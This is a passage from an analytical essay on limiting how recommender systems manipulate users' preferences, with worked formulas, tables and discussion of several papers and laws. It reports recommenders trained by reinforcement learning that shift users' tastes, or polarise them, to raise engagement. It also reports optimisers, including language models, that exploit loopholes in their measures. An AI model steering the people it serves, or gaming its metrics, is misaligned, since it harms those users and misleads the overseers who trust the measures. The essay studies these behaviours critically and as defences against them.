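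This null result weakens the idea that the reactions in the Twitter audit lead to lasting hostility. It leaves open whether recommendations change people's tastes in music, videos or games, which is closer to what preference shift measures. Milli and colleagues also note that such an experiment misses effects on what people post. If a platform's ranking rewards angry posts, its users may write more of them, and people with a chronological feed will see those posts too.

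Other live experiments measured clicks or other engagement, but not what people said they wanted. They include Facebook's reduction of borderline nudity, the flight website's decoy test and the trials of OneRec and Gryphon-v2.

None of the studies covered here varied model capacity, in either sense, on a live platform while measuring users' preferences. The claim that models with greater modelling ability are more sensitive to steering in their data therefore rests entirely on simulations.

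A platform could test part of this by training a pointwise model and a reranker on the same log, randomly assigning users to one or the other, and asking a sample of them whether they had wanted to see a particular item. With one answer per person, it would need about 500 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, the gap for political tweets, and about 4,400 to detect a difference of 0.06, the gap for all tweets. To test sensitivity to the training data as well, the platform would have to repeat the comparison with models trained on logs from a less click-seeking policy, such as one that ranked items by users' survey answers.

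## Recommendation as optimisation under a limit on manipulation

Zhu and colleagues advocate treating recommendation as an "optimization problem with constrained user preference manipulations". They don't propose a formula for the constraint or an algorithm for meeting it, but their metrics provide most of what a formula needs.

Let $\pi$ be a recommender's policy, $C(\pi)$ the clicks it gets per item shown and $F(\pi)$ the clicks on favourites per item shown. CTR is then $C$, and FCTR is $F/C$. A platform that wants as many clicks as possible while keeping FCTR at or above a floor $\tau$ would solve

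$$\max_\pi\; C(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\pi) - \tau\,C(\pi) \ge 0$$

The constraint comes from multiplying both sides of $F/C \ge \tau$ by $C$, which replaces the ratio with a sum over clicks that is easier to optimise. With a floor of 0.75, the platform needs at least three clicks on favourites for every click on something else.

### What a floor would cost

The two oracles from the search-log experiment give a rough idea of the price. Suppose a search engine used the click-seeking order on a randomly chosen share $g$ of its pages and the unbiased order on the rest. (This is a share of pages served to users, whereas the mix ratio is a share of training data.) The averages that Zhu and colleagues published then give

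$$C = 0.1961 + 0.0362\,g \qquad\qquad F = 0.1644 - 0.0366\,g$$

Setting $F = 0.75\,C$ gives a $g$ of about 0.27 and a CTR of about 0.206. Other floors work the same way.

| FCTR floor | Share of click-seeking pages | CTR | Clicks on favourites per 100 pages | Clicks on other items per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.838 (unbiased order only) | 0% | 0.196 | 82 | 16 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.200 | 80 | 20 |
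| 0.75 | 27% | 0.206 | 77 | 26 |
| 0.70 | 44% | 0.212 | 74 | 32 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.225 | 67 | 45 |
| 0.55 (click-seeking order only) | 100% | 0.232 | 64 | 52 |

Zhu and colleagues did not run this policy. The table's figures are calculated from their averages and depend a little on how FCTR is averaged. Averaging FCTR across pages, instead of pooling all the clicks, would allow 31 per cent of pages and a CTR of 0.207 at the 0.75 floor.

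With a floor of 0.75, the platform gets 5 per cent more clicks than with the unbiased order, compared with 18 per cent more under unlimited steering. Whatever the floor, steering gains about two clicks on other items for each click lost on a favourite, so the table shows no point at which the loss becomes too large for the gain.

A platform could do better by choosing which pages to steer. Suppose the click-seeking order gained three other clicks for each favourite click lost on half the pages, and only one on the other half. Using that order only on pages where it gained three would raise CTR to about 0.210 at the same floor.

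No real system could follow either policy, because both oracles rely on direct access to the simulated user. DeepFM, LambdaFM and SetRank, which had to learn from logs, did worse on both measures than the 27 per cent mixture, with CTRs of 0.201 to 0.203 and FCTRs of 0.72 to 0.75. Some of their shortfall in favourites comes from prediction error, which a floor would not reduce.

The floor also has a loophole because it applies only to the average. The steered 27 per cent of pages could all belong to the same 27 per cent of users, whose FCTR would be 0.55 while everyone else's stayed at 0.84. Preventing this requires a separate constraint for each user, which is harder to check because each user clicks only a few times.

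### A limit or a price

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrangian, which combines the objective and the constraint, is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = C(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(F(\pi) - \tau\,C(\pi)\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Collecting terms gives the value of each click to a ranking model: $1 + \lambda(1-\tau)$ for a favourite and $1 - \lambda\tau$ for anything else. With $\tau$ at 0.75 and $\lambda$ at 0.57, these are 1.14 and 0.57, so a click on a favourite counts double. The two oracles tie at this $\lambda$ because the click-seeking one gains two clicks on other items for each favourite click it loses.

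To enforce the floor, the platform would train a policy at some value of $\lambda$ and measure its FCTR. It would then raise $\lambda$ if FCTR is below the floor, lower $\lambda$ if FCTR is above it, and repeat. With a fixed penalty, engineers choose $\lambda$ once and accept whatever FCTR results.

A penalty and a floor behave differently when the model changes. Suppose engineers weight favourite clicks at 2.5 times other clicks. The old model's steered orders gain only two other clicks per favourite click lost, so the penalty rules them out. If a new reranker finds orders that gain three, the same penalty lets it use them on every page. A floor would raise the weight until FCTR recovered. If more expressive models are better at finding such orders, a penalty tuned on one model will weaken with each upgrade, and engineers would have to retune it.

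A hard limit may be impossible to meet, since even the unbiased order only reaches an FCTR of 0.84 on pages of random candidates. A relative floor mostly avoids this problem. For example, the system could be required to reach 90 per cent of the FCTR that the same items would get in preference order, which on these averages is about 0.75. A hard limit may also force the system to randomise. If every page offered the same two-for-one exchange, any weight above two would rule out steering altogether and any weight below two would allow it everywhere, so the 27 per cent mixture is possible only at the tie, when the weight is exactly two.

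### Capping preference shift

In the sequential setting the natural limit is on how far the user's tastes move. With $PS_T$ for preference shift after $T$ rounds and $\pi_U$ for the unbiased policy, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{clicks}_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[PS_T(\pi)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[PS_T(\pi_U)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The subtraction matters because an absolute cap of 0.5 would have ruled out even the most neutral policy in the game simulation, the unbiased oracle, which produced a shift of 0.65 on its own.

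The simplest way to apply such a cap is to train several models as usual and discard those that exceed it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.11, the three game models that ignore recent clicks would pass and the three that track them would fail. The company would then keep the static GRU, which gets 6 per cent fewer clicks than the dynamic BERT4Rec. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.12, all six models would pass and the company would keep BERT4Rec. The choice of model therefore depends on a difference of 0.01 in the cap, and the published shifts have no error bars.

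Dean and Morgenstern effectively study a limit on manipulation near zero. In their model, people's tastes move towards whatever they see and like. If two songs lie 30 degrees on either side of a listener's tastes, each song pulls her tastes towards itself, but the average of the two pulls points in her original direction. An app that balances the songs can therefore keep her tastes roughly constant. Her liking for them then stays at about 0.87, whereas repeating either one would push it towards 1. They give an algorithm that balances larger catalogues in the same way, provided that the items are varied enough and the app knows the listener's initial preferences. The total deviation from those preferences grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

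Enforcing a cap on preference shift requires more knowledge than enforcing a floor on FCTR. Dean and colleagues describe a user by an internal state, a rule for how recommendations update that state, and a rule for how the state produces behaviour. The behaviour rule is enough to calculate FCTR for a single page, but predicting preference shift also requires the update rule, which no platform can observe directly. They also find that work on recommenders has focused on anticipating and controlling effects on users, and much less on monitoring real interactions. Without that monitoring, nobody can check whether an update rule is right.

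### Penalising departures from "safe shifts"

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), describes how to learn the update rule from logs. A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices as input and estimates the user's current preferences. A choice rule, which assumes that people are more likely to choose items that suit them, converts this estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the logs. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use it to generate a slate, sample a choice from the network, add both to the history and repeat.

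They then need a standard for judging the forecast. Since nobody can list all the good ways for a person to change, they name a few that they consider unlikely to do much harm, the "safe shifts", and penalise departures from them. One is no change at all. The other, which they call the "natural" shift, is the change that would happen if the person received random recommendations. Write $u_t$ for the user's preferences under the recommender, $u_0$ for the initial ones, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for those the user would have developed under random recommendations, and $x_t$ for the item chosen. The recommender maximises the expected total of

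$$x_t^\top u_t \;+\; \nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0 \;+\; \nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}$$

The first term is ordinary engagement. The others measure how much the same item would have appealed to the user under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed without the recommender. Unlike FCTR, these terms give partial credit for an item close to the user's favourite.

The test used simulated people whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. People with preferences around 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. The recommenders were either myopic or trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to plan ahead. The penalised versions gave all three terms equal weight.

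| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised RL system got the most engagement by shifting people's preferences until they enjoyed items that they would originally, on balance, have slightly disliked. The penalty largely prevented this. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which would matter to most companies. The penalised systems were also trained to maximise the sum, so their high totals are evidence that the training worked but not that users were better off.

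The researchers calculated those figures using the true rules of the simulation. They also repeated the evaluation with the network learned from logs, which is what a platform would have to use. The network ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the value of those that steered users. It estimated the unpenalised RL system's value by "natural" preferences at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. For a second unpenalised system, trained entirely on users simulated by the network, the estimate was 1.48 and the true value was −1.83.

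This is a bigger problem for a hard limit than for a penalty. Choosing between recommenders only requires ranking them correctly, while enforcing a rule that the value by "natural" preferences must not fall below zero requires the estimated values themselves to be accurate. Both steering systems would have passed such a rule on the network's estimates.

Random recommendations are also an odd baseline for natural shifts in preference. The paper uses them to approximate a person who could survey all the content and choose freely. But if nine-tenths of a music catalogue is pop, random songs will mostly be pop, and a folk listener's "natural" shift may be towards pop. In the experiment, random recommendations also shifted people's preferences, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

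### Rewards that leave out the change in the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove a system's incentive to steer users instead of limiting how much it steers them. They call part of the world "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. Their main example is people's preferences.

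A recommendation can lead to a click directly or by changing the user's preferences, and a path-specific objective counts only the direct effect. Let $Z_a$ be the preferences a user would have after recommendation $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ those they would have after some default recommendation. An ordinary system maximises the expected reward $R(a, Z_a)$. The path-specific version maximises $R(a, Z_{\bar a})$, so it scores each recommendation as if the user had the preferences that the default would have produced.

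One conspiracy video is enough to convert Bob. If the system always calculates its reward from his original preferences, each conspiracy video lowers that reward by 100 points, so the system never shows him one, however far ahead it plans. If a friend converts Bob instead, the system can calculate its reward from his new preferences, and it will recommend the videos. The system may follow a change in his preferences as long as it does not gain reward from causing one.

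Freezing preferences is the crudest of three options. Designers can also write a rule for how preferences usually develop on their own, or simulate what would happen under a policy they trust. All three need assumptions that experiments can't fully check. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally can't separate the two routes beyond a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click visit more often. Several recommenders learn side by side, and at intervals copies of the best replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that decides which recommenders survive, calculating it using the preferences users would have had by default. Over 100 runs,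 all three versions they tested slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Users' loyalty, which they had chosen not to protect, changed about as much as before. Training took at most 15 per cent longer.

Preferences still drifted, though, even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender caused more drift because it repeatedly showed people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless, a condition they call stability. Their simulation does not meet this condition, and neither does Dean and Morgenstern's model, in which playing any song someone likes changes their taste.

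The method therefore sets no limit on how far users' tastes shift. It would do little to the training of GRU, DIN or BERT4Rec, because that training does not reward shifting tastes. It is better suited to choosing between finished models. A company could score each model on the clicks it would have earned if users' tastes had stayed the same, which is close to what Farquhar and colleagues did. This would remove the reward for picking whichever model happens to change users most profitably.

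### Constraints on a live video platform

Industry already uses constrained recommendation, though with a different kind of constraint. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Kuaishou put into full production. The system maximises total watch time while keeping responses such as likes, follows and shares above set minimums.

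In practice they replace the floors with something easier to train. They begin by training a policy $\pi_2$ purely to get interactions. They then train the main policy for watch time while keeping it close to $\pi_2$. With one such reference policy, the ideal compromise for choosing video $a$ is

$$\pi^*(a) \;\propto\; \pi_2(a)\,e^{A(a)/\lambda}$$

where $A(a)$ is how much better than average the video is for long-run watch time. Suppose the interaction policy would choose a cookery clip 60 per cent of the time and a prank clip 40 per cent, and the prank is better for watch time by 1 unit. With $\lambda$ at 1, the compromise shows the prank 64 per cent of the time. With $\lambda$ at 10, it shows it 42 per cent of the time, almost the interaction policy's own choice.

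The formulation starts from hard limits, but the engineers set $\lambda$ by hand, so this is a fixed penalty under the distinction above. The table shows changes relative to the platform's existing ranking model in a live test. The combined-reward method adds interactions to watch time.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
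| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method got the most watch time and avoided most of the damage to interactions. Comments still fell, which Cai and colleagues attribute to a natural trade-off with watch time. (They treat a 1 per cent change in interactions as significant on this platform, so the 0.6 per cent fall may be noise.)

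None of these quantities measures manipulation. Likes and shares are also forms of engagement, and a video that lures people in may get many of both. Requiring a minimum level of shares could even encourage steering, if people share what outrages them.

Cai and colleagues' engineering is still useful here because reports of regret would be rare compared with clicks, and they faced a similar imbalance. In their public test data, users gave a video a negative response labelled "hate" in only 0.048 per cent of views. When a single network learned the value of all responses together, the resulting policy's "hate" score was 28 per cent higher than that of a policy imitating the logged recommendations. Learning a separate value for each response made the score 8 per cent lower than the imitating policy's. If a rare signal of user harm were added to a recommender's reward, watch time would probably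 outweigh it unless the signal had its own model.

Keeping close to a reference policy has another advantage, which Cai and colleagues don't discuss. It limits the system's behaviour, which engineers can calculate, rather than changes in the user. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose items with the same probabilities. If it never exceeds $\varepsilon$ for any single recommendation, Pinsker's inequality implies that, after $T$ recommendations, the probability of any outcome for the user differs from its probability under the reference policy by at most $\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the difference is at most 10 percentage points after 20 recommendations. The bound covers both changed tastes and regret, and it needs no model of the user. But after 2,000 recommendations it reaches 100 points and guarantees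 nothing, so it is more useful for a single session than for a year of use. The reference policy must also not steer users itself, as with a ranking by their survey answers.

### Alternatives to a limit

If clicks are the wrong objective, a platform could replace them instead of adding a constraint. Ranking by what users say they want removes the reward for steering them toward something else. Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit suggests that it can also reduce anger and hostility, though it may make political content more one-sided. Survey answers are scarce, so a model has to predict most of them, and its errors create new ways to steer users. A company that depends on engagement may also accept a constraint that sets a floor on stated preferences sooner than a ranking based only on those preferences. The two approaches are easy to combine because the same survey answers could serve as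 the objective or define the floor.

A simpler method is to withhold inputs such as neighbouring items or recent clicks, so that the recommender can't exploit them. In the game simulation, leaving out recent clicks raised FCTR by 0.02 to 0.08 and reduced clicks by 4 to 8 per cent. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), a short forerunner of the safe-shifts paper, objects to the related idea of making systems myopic, which it calls "artificially stifling" their capabilities. Withholding inputs also leaves much of the steering in place, since even the static models got far fewer clicks on favourites than the unbiased oracle did.

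Training data may be a better place to intervene. The models in the simulations moved towards whichever oracle had collected their data, so a platform could reserve some traffic for a policy that ranks by stated preference and train mainly on those logs. Collecting data outside the usual ranking is practical. KuaiRand, the public dataset that Cai and colleagues used, includes videos that a real app showed at random. Users in the reserved traffic would get a less polished feed, and the platform would lose clicks. Clean data also does not protect against a system that keeps learning from its own experiments. Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated recommender learned to polarise people without any steered logs, because doing so raised its reward.

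Giving users control avoids having to define a good preference. A listener could reset her history, ask for less dance music or switch to a chronological feed. This allows changes that people want, which a cap can't easily separate from other changes. It works only for people who notice that they are being steered, and participants in the X study overestimated how well the feed matched their values. Controls also need to have an effect, so a platform could limit Barrier-to-Exit, the measure of users' effort that *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* applied to Amazon. It would need this limit alongside a cap on preference shift because a recommender that prevented any change in taste would satisfy the cap.

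Of these options, cleaner data and better objectives seem the most promising, because neither requires a forecast of how each person will change.

### Can a platform limit something it can't observe?

A live platform has no record of its users' initial preferences, but it can try to work backwards. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which a person's initial preferences can be recovered from their reactions, even though each recommendation changes them. In their model with a constant $\eta$, which sets how impressionable people are, a listener's liking for a song she hears repeatedly follows

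$$\frac{1}{(p_0^\top q)^2} - 1 \;=\; (1+\eta)^{2t}\left(\frac{1}{(p_t^\top q)^2} - 1\right)$$

An app can estimate a user's original taste accurately only if it accurately estimates $\eta$, which measures how easily her taste changes. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and her liking is 0.83 after ten plays, it must have started at 0.5. An app that wrongly assumed an $\eta$ of 0.05 would put the starting point at 0.68 and conclude that it had moved her liking about half as far as it had.

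The overgenerous estimates in the safe-shifts experiment also suggest that a platform enforcing a limit on an estimated quantity should leave a wide margin and check the estimates against data from people who have received random or survey-ranked feeds. Unreliable estimates considerably weaken the case for a hard limit, but they also weaken the case for a penalty, and using neither amounts to assuming that steering does users no harm.

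### Gaming the limit

Any system that optimises against a measure may satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. With an FCTR floor, the platform gains from anything that makes profitable items count as favourites. For instance, if the platform estimates a user's initial preferences from early clicks, lurid thumbnails in the user's first week would permanently loosen the constraint.

The safe-shifts experiment found no sign that the penalised RL system, which trained only on the learned network, exploited the network's errors. Doing so would have raised its estimated score well above its true score, but the estimate was 15.15 and the true score 15.52. This offers only a little reassurance, because the system could choose from just six kinds of slate and so had little room to find a loophole. Language models trained against automatic judges have far more room, and the studies from 2022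 to 2026 described earlier found that they often exploit loopholes. A recommender with millions of items is closer to the situation of those language models. The usual defence is to audit with a measure that plays no part in training, such as a survey question that engineers never optimise, and to replace that measure when it starts to diverge from what users report in interviews.

### Changes that people welcome

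A cap on preference shift would block welcome changes of taste along with regretted ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static, and that their list of safe shifts will wrongly penalise some harmless recommenders.

The cap would work better if it applied only to change beyond what a neutral feed would cause, and if it exempted changes that a user has asked for. It would also help to limit how fast a user's tastes change instead of how far, in line with the objection to rapid shifts in *Constructive Alignment*. A listener's tastes could then end up anywhere, but she would have time to notice and object. Because slow drift may be the hardest kind to notice, a speed limit would work best with an occasional summary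 of how her listening has changed.

These exemptions all need information that clicks don't contain, so a floor on stated preferences seems a better first constraint than a cap on change. It lets people's tastes change as long as they still say, at each point, that they want what they are getting. It would fail in Bob's case, because after his conversion he would say he wanted what he was getting.

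### Who sets the number

Someone still has to choose the floor. The search-log table offers no basis for the choice, because favourite clicks trade for other clicks at the same rate at every level. A company choosing for itself would probably pick a floor that its current system already meets. Users could choose their own, but most people leave settings alone and would end up with the default. A regulator would need access to the platform's user model or its survey data to set one.

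Current law doesn't set such a number. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders. The largest platforms must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their recommenders. The EU's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A lower FCTR alone would hardly meet that test. In the United States, the most specific rules on feeds are state laws about children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, restrict personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent. The industry group NetChoice has challenged the California law in court. These laws regulate disclosure,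 choice, harm and the use of personal data, and a platform could comply with all of them without measuring how far its recommender moves people from what they favoured.
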